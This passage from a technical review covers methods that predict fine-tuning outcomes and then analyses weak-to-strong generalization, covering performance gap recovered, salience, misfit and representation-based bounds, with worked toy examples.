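The selection method fine-tunes each model on a subset, then on half of it, then a quarter and so on, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and subset size instead of fitting this formula directly. When a new point is far from the line, which suggests that the flat part of the curve has begun, the method stops and extends the line to the full dataset. With the smallest budget, its predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the true results, compared with 0.59 for fitting the new law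 and 0.52 for fitting the old one.

The table gives averages over seven budgets, from 1/512 to 1/8 of the data. The last three columns show where the chosen model falls between the worst (0%) and the best (100%).

| | Correlation: instructions | Correlation: translation | Correlation: summaries | Choice: instructions | Choice: translation | Choice: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 92% | 99% | 95% |
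| One run on the subset | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 76% | 99% | 79% |
| Performance before training | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 | 85% | 84% | 71% |
| Model size | −0.21 | 0.36 | −0.24 | 60% | 23% | 71% |

Extrapolation takes up to twice as much compute as one run on the same subset, but it had higher correlations than a single run on twice as much data. A single run can underrate a model that learns slowly at first. In one case, a Cerebras-GPT model with 256 million parameters looked best on about 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT, with 124 million, overtook it on the full dataset.

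The reported saving, a factor of hundreds, depends on having a very large dataset. A 512th of a dataset with 1.6 million examples is about 3,200 examples, enough for several runs of decreasing size. A user with only 3,000 examples in total would have to use a large share of them for the same runs.

Another weakness is that the experiments compare loss per token across models that split text differently. Suppose two models give a translation the same probability, with a total loss of 20. If one model splits the translation into 10 tokens and the other into 20, their losses per token are 2 and 1, so the second looks better even though both predict the translation equally well. The translation task was from English into Chinese, and the pool included both English models such as GPT-2 and the multilingual mT5, which split Chinese very differently. This may partly explain why model size predicted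 the results so poorly.

### Free energy

Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, try to choose a checkpoint before the target task is known. Like LogME, their criterion is based on Bayesian evidence, but it averages over the weights of the body near the checkpoint instead of the weights of a new head. For a target dataset of $m$ examples, the free energy of a checkpoint $w^*$ is

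$$F=-\log\int_{\text{near }w^*}e^{-mK(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw\ \approx\ mK^*+\lambda\log m.$$

$K(w)$ is the expected loss on the target task above the lowest possible loss, $K^*$ is its smallest value near the checkpoint, and $\varphi$ is a prior. The complexity $\lambda$ is lower when a larger share of the nearby weights do almost equally well. Lower free energy is better. Suppose one checkpoint has $K^*=0.1$ and $\lambda=50$, and another has $K^*=0.2$ and $\lambda=30$. With 500 examples, their free energies are 361 and 286, so the second checkpoint is better because its lower complexity outweighs its higher loss. With 5,000 examples, they are 926 and 1,256, so the first is better.

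Because the target data are unavailable, Munn and Wei calculate the same quantity on the pretraining data. They prove that it limits the free energy on the target task if no target example is far more likely in the target data than in the pretraining data. They acknowledge that the theorem is uninformative if a model pretrained only on horses must recognise cars, because the ratio of these two probabilities is then infinite. But their main experiment has the same problem, since its 64 pretraining classes and 20 fine-tuning classes do not overlap.

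The criterion still worked well in that experiment, which used small image classifiers of a single design, pretrained with different settings. Free energy had a Pearson correlation with fine-tuned accuracy of −0.82 when the networks were fine-tuned on the full target dataset and −0.89 when they were fine-tuned on five examples per class. For neural collapse, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.19. The networks often had nearly the same pretraining loss, so it could not be used to distinguish them.

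No such test has been done on language models, and Munn and Wei say the calculation is still difficult for models with tens of billions of parameters. The criterion also gives each checkpoint the same value for every target task, so it cannot be used to pick one checkpoint for medicine and another for law.

### Predicting the result of a training run

*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and predicts which datasets and training settings will work. It represents each candidate run with 24 numbers. Fourteen describe the dataset, including its size, its share of near-duplicates and how predictable its text is to a language model. The other ten come from the first 100 training steps and include how steadily the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. A set of decision trees fitted to past runs predicts the run's score from these numbers.

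The main experiment used over 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and predicted accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the results for 370 runs not used in fitting.

| | Typical error, points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating the trial run's loss | 7.43 | 33% |
| Dataset features only | 3.50 | 49% |
| Trial-run features only | 3.38 | 56% |
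| ProxyLM (results of smaller models) | 2.11 | 86% |
| TuneAhead | 1.47 | 95% |

The two kinds of features clearly complement each other, but the runs varied widely in accuracy. More than half finished below 50%, and one that Luo and colleagues analysed in detail reached only 20%, worse than guessing among four options. Much of the task is therefore recognising runs that will damage the model, which is easier than choosing between two good datasets.

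The method also needs many past runs on the same model. With about 400 runs on Llama-3-8B, its error was 5.02 points, compared with 6.76 for ProxyLM. At about 3 GPU-hours per run, the initial 1,300 runs take 3,900 GPU-hours. If a user only wants runs that exceed 55% accuracy, skipping those predicted to fall short saves 58% of the computing time and keeps 94.5% of the successful runs. At that rate, the user would have to screen more than 2,000 further candidates to save as much computing time as the initial runs used.

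### Predicting side effects with a sparse autoencoder

Training a model on one subject can change its performance on others. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to predict which subjects will be most affected. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's internal vector into a much longer one whose entries are mostly zero. Each entry tends to respond to a single concept, such as a type of mathematical argument.

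The method assumes that showing a model worked examples in a prompt affects the same entries as training on them. It puts two training examples in the prompt and finds the 100 entries that change most, a set called $S$ here. In one test, 57 of these were also among the 100 that changed most in actual training. The score for another subject is the average effect of that subject's own worked examples $c$ on the same entries:

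$$\text{score}=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j\in S}\bigl(h_j(c,x)-h_j(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $h_j(x)$ is the value of entry $j$ for a question $x$. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 817 mathematics problems and compared this score with the changes in accuracy on subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The Pearson correlations were 0.77, 0.78 and 0.81. For a simpler version of the score, which adds up the entries' values without worked examples, the correlations ranged from 0.60 to 0.90.

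The score predicts the size of a change but not its direction. Nearly all the changes were losses, so a high score usually predicted a large loss. The researchers also used only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which tends to raise a correlation. For example, if a score has a correlation of 0.60 over 14 subjects with normally distributed changes, dropping the middle six would raise it to about 0.70.

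Someone who had already fine-tuned one model on these problems could use its results to predict the changes in other models about as well as the score does, though this requires an actual training run. Engineering lost by far the most in all three models, and the published changes in one model correlate with those in another at 0.72 to 0.77, even with the middle subjects included. The score was much less accurate for reinforcement learning, because the prompt examples did not identify the right entries.

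### Against the largest or newest model

The methods differ in what they need and predict, so their correlations are not directly comparable.

| | Data needed | Training needed | What it predicts | Baseline beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogME for encoders | Labelled target examples | None | Order of encoders after training | Most of 12 practitioners |
| Rectified scaling law | Part of the target dataset | Several small runs per model | Loss after training on all the data | Model size, present performance, one small run |
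| Free energy | Pretraining data | None, but repeated sampling of weights | Order of checkpoints after training | Neural collapse |
| TuneAhead | The whole training dataset | 100 steps per candidate, plus hundreds of past runs | Test accuracy after a run | ProxyLM |
| Sparse-autoencoder score | Worked examples from each subject | A sparse autoencoder for the model | Size of the change in each subject | Similarity between subjects |
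| Checkpoint probes | Questions with measured success rates | A small probe | Present success on each question | Loss, linear probe |

Of the six methods, only the extrapolation method has beaten the rule of choosing the largest model in a direct test, and the problem with loss per token affects that test. None of the six has been compared with choosing the newest model. Neither rule would be a relevant baseline for free energy, which compares checkpoints of one design, for TuneAhead, which compares training runs, or for the sparse-autoencoder score, which compares subjects.

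The eight models that Huang, Wei and Wang fine-tuned give a rough idea of how well such rules work. The three largest, with about 9 billion parameters each, came between fifth and eighth on PubMedQA and second, fourth and sixth on BillSum. The newest, Ministral-8B, came fourth on PubMedQA and fifth on BillSum. It scored 0.011 and 0.008 below the best model, so a selection method could have improved very little on choosing it for these tasks.

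## What decides the size of a weak-to-strong gain

The scores and trial runs described so far predict how well a model will do after training on correct labels. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model trains on labels from a smaller one, and it often ends up more accurate than the smaller model even though some of the labels are wrong. Predicting which tasks will show a large gain is harder than ordinary transferability estimation because the gain depends on both models and on the smaller model's errors.

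Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the experiment as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. For each task they trained three models:

- The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model fine-tuned on true labels, using half of the training data.
- The strong student is a larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's predictions for the other half.
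- The strong ceiling is the same larger model fine-tuned on true labels.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest.

### Gain in points and performance gap recovered

The simplest measure of success is the gain in points, which is the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues mainly report the performance gap recovered (PGR):

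$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}$$

PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor. The gain in points is PGR multiplied by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, so one student can gain more points than another but have a lower PGR. In one experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image network with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, and the students were linear heads on the frozen features of two self-supervised networks. The first student gained 4.1 points and had a PGR of 58%. The second gained 7.6 points but had a PGR of 42%, because its ceiling was 74.9%, compared with 63.7% for the first.

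PGR is also very sensitive to noise when the gap is small. Suppose the supervisor's accuracy is 80%, the student's is 82% and the ceiling is 84%. The PGR is 0.5, but an error of one point in the student's accuracy would change it to 0.25 or 0.75. With 1,000 test examples, the standard error of the student's accuracy is 1.2 points, or 0.3 in PGR. If the ceiling were 100%, the same 1.2 points would change PGR by only 0.06. Some of the error cancels because all three models are usually tested on the same examples, but differences between training runs add to it.

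*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used a 1-billion-parameter language model to supervise an 8-billion-parameter one in judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The supervisor's accuracy was 69.7% and the ceiling was 71.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning gained half a point, for a PGR of 31%, while a method that combined several supervisors lost 3.5 points, for a PGR of −218%. A single task with such an extreme PGR could dominate a correlation between forecasts and PGR. The gain in points avoids this problem but depends heavily on how far apart the two models are to begin with, so a test of forecasts should report both measures.

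### Results by task

Burns and colleagues tested models on three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best next move in a puzzle. The reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

| | Language tasks (median) | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
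|---|---|---|---|
| Typical PGR | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% when the models are close in size | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |

Some of the variation comes from differences in training rather than from the tasks. The students went through the data twice for the language tasks, five times for chess and once for reward modelling. Only the language students stopped early, when their agreement with the weak labels on held-out examples was highest. The lack of early stopping probably doesn't explain the low PGR in reward modelling, because stopping at the best point according to the true labels, which a real user could not do, raised it by only about 5 percentage points.

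The training method can matter as much as the task, so a forecast of PGR applies only to a particular training method. In one variant, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it slightly lowered the results of smaller students.

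A positive gain also doesn't show that the weak labels improved the strong model, because PGR doesn't measure how well the strong model performed before fine-tuning. Some chess students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning. On seven of the language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labelled examples often worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels. Much of the gain on such tasks may come from abilities the strong model already had.

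### Is the concept already salient?

Burns and colleagues suggest that weak labels work well if the concept is already "salient" to the strong model. The model then only has to learn from the labels which of its existing concepts to use. One measure of salience they propose is the accuracy of a linear probe on the model's final features.

On a subset of the language tasks, probes trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned the strong model on weak labels and trained a new probe on true labels, which reached 78%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the features.

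They also tried to make human preferences more salient before reward modelling by training the strong model to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without labels showing which answers people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even relative to a ceiling that had the same extra training. Some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the strong model may have learned useful information from the text itself.

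These experiments fit the salience hypothesis, but they don't test whether tasks with more accurate probes have higher PGRs. Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested salience by changing the strong model while keeping the supervisor fixed. Their strong models were 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, and the supervisors were versions with about 1 billion parameters. The tasks were to predict which answers people would judge more helpful or less harmful. Students based on the earliest checkpoints did worse than their supervisors, but those based on later checkpoints overtook them and then levelled off. In one case, the accuracy of a linear probe explained about 90% of the variance in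 the students' accuracy, and probes generally predicted it better than the pretraining loss did.

This is good evidence that salience helps when the supervisor and the task stay the same. But the correlation is partly built into the experiment, because the students were also linear heads on frozen features and differed from the probes only in training on weak labels instead of true ones. The experiment also compared only checkpoints of one model, so it gives little evidence about comparisons between tasks or supervisors.

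### Students that do worse than their supervisors

Weak supervision can fail even if the strong model has much better features. Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet to label images for a self-supervised ResNet-50. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the student recovered 74% of the gap. They then repeated the experiment with 19 kinds of image corruption, such as fog, blur and random noise, although AlexNet had trained only on ordinary images. They report that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

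That count comes from averaging the PGRs of two set-ups. With the original AlexNet as supervisor, the student did worse on six corruptions. With versions of AlexNet whose heads the researchers had retrained, it did worse on 14. One of the 11, fog, is doubtful because its published PGR in the second set-up is negative even though the published accuracies show a small gain. Most of the failures were small, with an average PGR between −3% and 0 for ten of the 11 corruptions and −8% for the other, glass blur.

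A negligible gain is a poor result here, because the supervisors were right on less than a quarter of the images with these 11 corruptions, while the strong model could reach 31% to 49% with true labels. But the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the student improves. The original AlexNet was right on only 12% of images with one kind of blur, and the student did slightly better than its supervisor in both set-ups. The average gain was about zero on spattered images, though AlexNet was right on 23% of them.

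### Why a score for the strong model is not enough

Linear probes, LogME and H-score all measure how well the strong model's features fit the true labels, but they do not account for the weak supervisor. A toy model in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) shows how much this omission can matter.

The label $y$ is a normally distributed number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to $y$. The weak model has the feature

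$$q=\sqrt{\eta}\,y+\sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1, and $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much signal the feature carries. Both models also have many small noise features, which have almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. With plenty of data, the three linear heads behave as follows:

- The weak supervisor's best prediction is $\sqrt\eta\,q=\eta y+\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$. Its mean squared error is $(1-\eta)^2+\eta(1-\eta)=1-\eta$.
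- The strong student tries to match that prediction, but its features contain no trace of $\zeta$. It can only learn $\eta y$, so its error is $(1-\eta)^2$.
- The strong ceiling predicts $y$ exactly, so its error is 0.

Since lower error is better here, PGR is the fall in error from supervisor to student divided by the fall from supervisor to ceiling:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{(1-\eta)-(1-\eta)^2}{(1-\eta)-0}=\eta$$

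| Signal in the weak feature, $\eta$ | Weak error | Student error | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The strong features and the true labels are the same in every row, so any score based only on them is also constant, yet PGR can take any value from 0 to 1. The absolute gain, $\eta(1-\eta)$, is largest for a mediocre supervisor, because a poor one provides little signal and a good one leaves little room for improvement.

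The result depends on measuring squared error. The student's prediction $\eta y$ has the correct sign and is wrong only in scale, so if the task were to predict whether $y$ is positive, the student would be perfect for any $\eta$ above 0.

Giving the strong model a second feature equal to $\zeta$ extends the argument to classification. This feature is irrelevant to the true labels, so the ceiling and the H-score don't change. But the student can use it to reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, errors included, so its PGR is 0. With $\eta=0.6$, the supervisor gets the sign right 78% of the time, and so does a student with the second feature. A student without it is always right. A user who knew both the supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's score could not tell these two cases apart.

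The strong features and the true labels thus determine the ceiling, but the gain also depends on which of the supervisor's errors the strong features can reproduce. (Xue and colleagues prove a general version of this, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Equally accurate supervisors with different errors

Burns and colleagues found the same effect with real features. They trained linear heads on a language model's features for a set of science questions. In one test, the supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could copy the supervisor perfectly. The student hardly improved on the supervisor. In another test, they made weak labels as accurate as the supervisor's by flipping true labels at random, and the student did much better than its labels.

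Random errors in the supervisor's labels do little harm because they have no pattern for the student to learn. If each label has a 20% chance of being wrong, regardless of the input, the correct answer is still the most likely label for every input, so a student with enough data can learn it. But if the supervisor gets every long question wrong, the student can learn to make the same errors.

They also made copying trivial for fine-tuned models by adding the supervisor's answer to the text of each question. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and with the extra loss term for confident predictions, from around 80% to 5%.

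In the ordinary language experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the supervisors. Language models learn from human text, so human errors may be easier for them to reproduce than a small model's errors.

### Misfit: what the student fails to copy

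If a student improves by not reproducing its supervisor's errors, its disagreement with the supervisor should indicate how much it has gained. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove this for squared error in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call the mean squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the misfit.

Let $w(x)$ be the supervisor's prediction, $s(x)$ the student's and $t(x)$ the true label. The proof assumes that the strong model can represent the true labels perfectly, and that training finds the function closest to $w$ among all those the strong model can represent. It also assumes that this set of functions is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. The set of linear heads on frozen features is convex.

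Writing $w-t$ as $(w-s)+(s-t)$ and taking the mean square gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E(w-t)^2}_{\text{weak error}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E(s-t)^2}_{\text{student error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E(w-s)^2}_{\text{misfit}}+2\,\mathbb E\big[(w-s)(s-t)\big].$$

It remains to show that the last term can't be negative. Move the student a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards the truth, to $s+\epsilon(t-s)$. By convexity, this is still a function that the strong model can represent, so it can't be closer to $w$ than $s$ is:

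$$\mathbb E(w-s)^2-2\epsilon\,\mathbb E\big[(w-s)(t-s)\big]+\epsilon^2\,\mathbb E(t-s)^2\ \ge\ \mathbb E(w-s)^2$$

Subtracting the misfit from both sides, dividing by $\epsilon$ and letting $\epsilon$ go to 0 gives $\mathbb E[(w-s)(t-s)]\le 0$. Reversing the sign of the second factor shows that the last term of the first equation is at least 0. Therefore

$$\text{weak error}-\text{student error}\ \ge\ \text{misfit}.$$

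For linear heads with unrestricted weights, the two sides are equal, because one can also move away from the truth, and the same argument then gives the opposite inequality. In the toy model, the student fails to copy $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$, so the misfit is $\eta(1-\eta)$, which equals the gain.

Misfit has to be measured on new inputs. In the toy model, the many small noise features let the student match the weak labels almost perfectly on the training examples, so the misfit there is close to 0 regardless of the gain.

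The result depends on the assumption that the strong model could represent the truth. If the supervisor is perfect and the student can't match it, every disagreement is the student's mistake, and the misfit equals the loss. Charikar and colleagues saw this in simulations when they swapped the weak and strong models. They also saw it without a swap when they pretrained both networks on very little data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. Misfit alone therefore doesn't show whether the student gained or lost.

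They also tested the result on real data, with a large pretrained model for molecules as the student and much smaller ones as supervisors. The gain was close to the misfit on three datasets of chemical properties. To choose among students trained by different supervisors, they suggest subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and picking the student with the lowest result. When the task was to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this method picked the best of eight students, and its ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.79 with the true one, compared with 0.57 for ranking the supervisors by size. All eight students' errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than the calculated values, so the exact inequality did not hold. Charikar and colleagues' more general theorem allows for such shortfalls when the features are imperfect or the data limited.

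The rule has limited practical use because calculating the supervisor's error requires true labels, and a user who has them can measure each student's error directly.

The theorem does not cover classification, as Charikar and colleagues acknowledge, and for accuracy on yes-or-no tasks the inequality is reversed. The gain can't exceed the rate at which the student disagrees with its supervisor, because the student can gain only on examples where they disagree. If the two disagree on 10% of examples and the student is right on 6% and wrong on 4%, it gains only two percentage points.

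The main problem with using misfit for forecasting is that it can be measured only after the student is trained. Training a linear head on frozen features takes little computing, but with full fine-tuning, measuring misfit requires the training run whose result the user wants to predict.

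## Predicting the gain from weak and strong representations

Xue and colleagues derive a formula for how much of a supervisor's error its student will copy when both are linear heads on frozen features. The formula uses both models' features and the true labels, and doesn't require training the student. They also derive a version that doesn't need labels and test how well it predicts which supervisors produce the most accurate students.

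### How much of the error the student copies

The derivation splits each model's features into a principal part and a remainder. The principal part contains the directions whose variances and relation to the labels are nearly the same in the sample as in the population. The remainder may contain thousands of directions, as long as all of them are weak. Different training examples should have almost no similarity to each other in the remainder, so that its kernel matrix, divided by the number of examples $n$, is close to $\gamma I$ for some number $\gamma$.

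Like the small noise features in the toy model, the remainder has almost no effect on predictions for new inputs. It only weakens what the head learns from the principal part, as an extra ridge penalty of size $\gamma$ would.

Let $K_w$ and $K_s$ be the kernel matrices of the weak and strong models' principal parts on the $n$ inputs used to train the student, and let $\beta_w$ and $\beta_s$ be the ridge penalties. Define

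$$P_w=\tfrac1n K_w\left(\tfrac1n K_w+(\beta_w+\gamma_w)I\right)^{-1},\qquad P_s=\tfrac1n K_s\left(\tfrac1n K_s+(\beta_s+\gamma_s)I\right)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying a list of labels by $P_w$ gives the predictions the weak model's principal part makes after training on those labels. Without the ridge penalty, $P_w$ would be an ordinary projection, which keeps every pattern the principal features can produce and removes the rest. The penalty smooths this cut-off by shrinking patterns with small eigenvalues.

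The result follows in three steps:

1. The supervisor learned from a different labelled sample. Because its principal part looks the same in both samples, its head is nearly the one it would have learned from the student's inputs and their true labels $y$. Its predictions on those inputs are therefore about $P_w y$, and its errors are $(I-P_w)y$.
2. The student trains on $P_w y$ and the strong ceiling on $y$. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so the ceiling's predictions minus the student's are $P_s y-P_sP_w y=P_s(I-P_w)y$.
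3. The remainder hardly matters on new inputs, and the principal part behaves there as it does in the sample. The mean squared difference on new inputs is therefore close to the one in step 2.

The gap between student and ceiling, meaning the mean squared difference between their predictions, is then

$$\text{gap}\approx\left\|P_s(I-P_w)\frac{y}{\sqrt n}\right\|^2,$$

with an error that vanishes as the samples grow. The matrix $I-P_w$ keeps what the weak model cannot learn, and $P_s$ keeps the part of this that the strong model can.

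The four-point example shows how two equally capable students can differ. The labels are $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and the supervisor is model A, whose only feature is $(2,1,-1,-2)$. We assume no penalties and treat the four points as the whole population. The supervisor predicts $(1.2,0.6,-0.6,-1.2)$, so its errors are $(-0.2,0.4,-0.4,0.2)$, with a mean square of 0.1.

Model D has the single feature $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and model E has the two features $(2,1,-1,-2)$ and $(1,-2,2,-1)$. Both could fit the true labels perfectly. The supervisor's errors are −0.2 times model E's second feature, so model E reproduces all of them and its gap is 0.1. Only a tenth of the squared error lies along model D's feature, so model D's gap is 0.01.

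### From the gap to the gain

A small gap doesn't by itself mean a large gain, since the supervisor may already be almost as good as the ceiling. With small penalties, the ceiling's remaining errors are uncorrelated with anything the strong features can produce. The student's error is then the ceiling's error plus the gap, which gives

$$\text{gain}\approx\text{weak error}-\text{ceiling error}-\text{gap},\qquad \text{PGR}\approx1-\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{weak error}-\text{ceiling error}}.$$

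PGR is 0.9 for model D and 0 for model E. With true labels, the same matrices also give the weak error, which is about $\|(I-P_w)y\|^2/n$, and the ceiling error, which is about $\|(I-P_s)y\|^2/n$.

The supervisor's error can also limit the gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies networks with a random, fixed hidden layer and a trained output layer. Its approximate formulas imply that if the target has a variance of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's. Model D happens to reach this limit, since $0.1^2=0.01$. Under this limit, the gain is at most 0.25 for a supervisor with an error of 0.5, and at most 0.09 for one with an error of 0.1. A forecast based on two sets of features therefore has to beat one based on the supervisor's error alone.

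### A norm that needs no labels

To remove the labels from the formula, Xue and colleagues assume the worst case. The operator norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any vector. If $C$ is the mean squared label, then

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ C\,\|P_s(I-P_w)\|_{\text{op}}^2$$

up to the same vanishing error. Anyone with unlabelled inputs and both models can calculate the norm, which is never above 1. For supervisor A, it is 0.32 with model D as the student and 1 with model E. The corresponding bounds on the gap are 0.1 and 1, ten times the actual gaps, but they put the two students in the right order.

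A second version, $\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|_{\text{op}}$, gives a tighter bound when the ceiling is nearly perfect. For model D, that bound is exactly 0.01. In the experiments, the two norms worked about equally well.

With real models, nobody knows exactly where the principal part ends or how much the training procedure acts like a penalty. Xue and colleagues replace these unknowns with two settings for each model. One is a threshold $\alpha$, which discards directions whose variance is less than $\alpha$ times the largest variance. The other is an effective penalty, which represents $\beta+\gamma$ and other influences such as early stopping.

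They tested the norm in three experiments, each with one strong model and many supervisors:

| | Molecules | Text embeddings | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | MolBERT | NV-Embed-v2 | Qwen-7B |
| Supervisors | 150 small transformers | 22 embedding models | 28 smaller language models |
| Tasks | Three physical properties | Two tests of moral judgement | Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension |
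| Training | Linear head | Linear head | All weights |
| Settings for the norm | The same for all tasks | The same for both tasks | Best of 98 combinations for each task |

In all three experiments, the norm had a strong Spearman correlation with the student's error. The result for full fine-tuning is the most surprising, because the theorem assumes frozen features. Last-layer features worked less well in that experiment, so Xue and colleagues used activations from all layers of the pretrained models.

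Choosing the best of 98 combinations probably inflated the correlations for the language models, but it cannot explain them entirely, because even the worst combination gave a correlation of about 0.6 on each of the three tasks. With 28 supervisors, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.8. Choosing the best combination also requires knowing the students' errors, which weakens the claim that the method needs no labels.

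The norm also predicted differences that size did not. Some of the smallest molecular models, with 64 hidden units, were better supervisors than models with 128 units and less pretraining. Among the language models with at most 8,000 activation values, the norm still predicted the student's error on the reading task well, although size predicted it poorly.

The 150 molecular models provide less evidence than 150 independent models would, because many are near-copies of each other. They come in three sizes, each pretrained for 1 to 50 epochs.

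More seriously, these correlations are with the student's error, not its gain. In the toy model described earlier, where $\eta$ is the share of signal in the weak feature, the norm is $\sqrt{1-\eta}$ and the student's error is $(1-\eta)^2$, so the norm ranks the students' errors perfectly. But the gain is 0.09 for both $\eta=0.1$ and $\eta=0.9$, while the norm is 0.95 and 0.32 respectively. Better supervisors usually produce better students, so the supervisor's own error would probably predict the student's error well too. Xue and colleagues instead compare the norm with size and the number of principal directions, which are easier to beat.

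### Two tasks with the same inputs

All three experiments compare supervisors for a fixed task and a fixed strong model. Predicting which tasks will show large gains requires fixing both models and varying the task. The norm can't predict differences in gain between tasks with the same inputs, because it doesn't depend on the labels. For a set of product reviews, it has the same value whether the task is to decide if the customer is satisfied or if the parcel arrived late.

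The four points show how different two such tasks can be. The supervisor is again model A.

| Labels | Student | Norm | Weak error | Ceiling error | Gap | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | Model D | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | Model D | 0.32 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.09 | 1.09 | −0.19 |
| $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | Model E | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
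| $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | Model E | 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

With model D as the student, one task has a gain and the other a loss, although the norm is the same for both. Averaging over all possible labels instead of taking the worst case would give less extreme values, but still the same ones for both tasks.

Tasks with different inputs generally have different norms, so one could rank a collection of tasks by norm. The ranking would show how differently the two models represent each task's texts, which may have little to do with the labels. The norm may also be close to 1 for most tasks if the strong model has many principal directions, since a single direction that the weak model lacks is enough to bring it there.

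*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives a bound that counts directions instead of taking the worst one. It covers the case where the supervisor's errors come from noise in its training labels. Let $d_w$ and $d_s$ be the numbers of directions that the weak and strong models use, $d_{s\wedge w}$ the size of their overlap, and $N$ the number of examples with weak labels. If both models can represent the target almost perfectly, the bound simplifies to

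$$\text{PGR}\ \ge\ \left(1-\frac{d_{s\wedge w}}{d_w}\right)\left(1-\frac{d_s}{N}\right).$$

With 100 weak directions, 50 strong ones, an overlap of 40 and 1,000 examples, PGR is at least $0.6\times0.95=0.57$. The student avoids the noise that the supervisor picked up in directions they don't share. But the labels affect the bound only through how well each model can represent the target, so this bound, too, is the same for any two tasks that have the same inputs and that both models can represent.

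### Weak labels and small trusted samples

The version of the formula with labels gives the correct gap in all four rows of the table, but it needs the true labels of the student's training inputs. Anyone who has those could train the strong model on them directly.

Substituting the supervisor's predictions for the true labels does not work, because those predictions contain only what the supervisor's features can express. The predictions are $P_w y$, so the formula would give $P_s(I-P_w)P_w y$. If $P_w$ is an exact projection, $(I-P_w)P_w=0$, and the predicted gap is 0 for every task. The penalty makes the predicted gap slightly positive, but only because it shrinks the predictions.

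Rounding the predictions to 1 or −1 doesn't solve the problem either. On the four points, the supervisor predicts $(1.2,0.6,-0.6,-1.2)$ for one task and $(0.4,0.2,-0.2,-0.4)$ for the other. Both round to $(1,1,-1,-1)$, so both tasks would get the same forecast.

The misfit, $\|(I-P_s)P_w y\|^2/n$, measures how much of the weak supervision the strong features cannot reproduce, and it can be computed from weak labels alone. Charikar and colleagues proved that it equals the gain for linear heads if the strong model can represent the truth. For model D, the misfit on the first task is 0.09, which matches the actual gain. On the second task it is 0.01, but the student loses 0.19 because model D can't represent those labels. Distinguishing the two cases requires some true labels.

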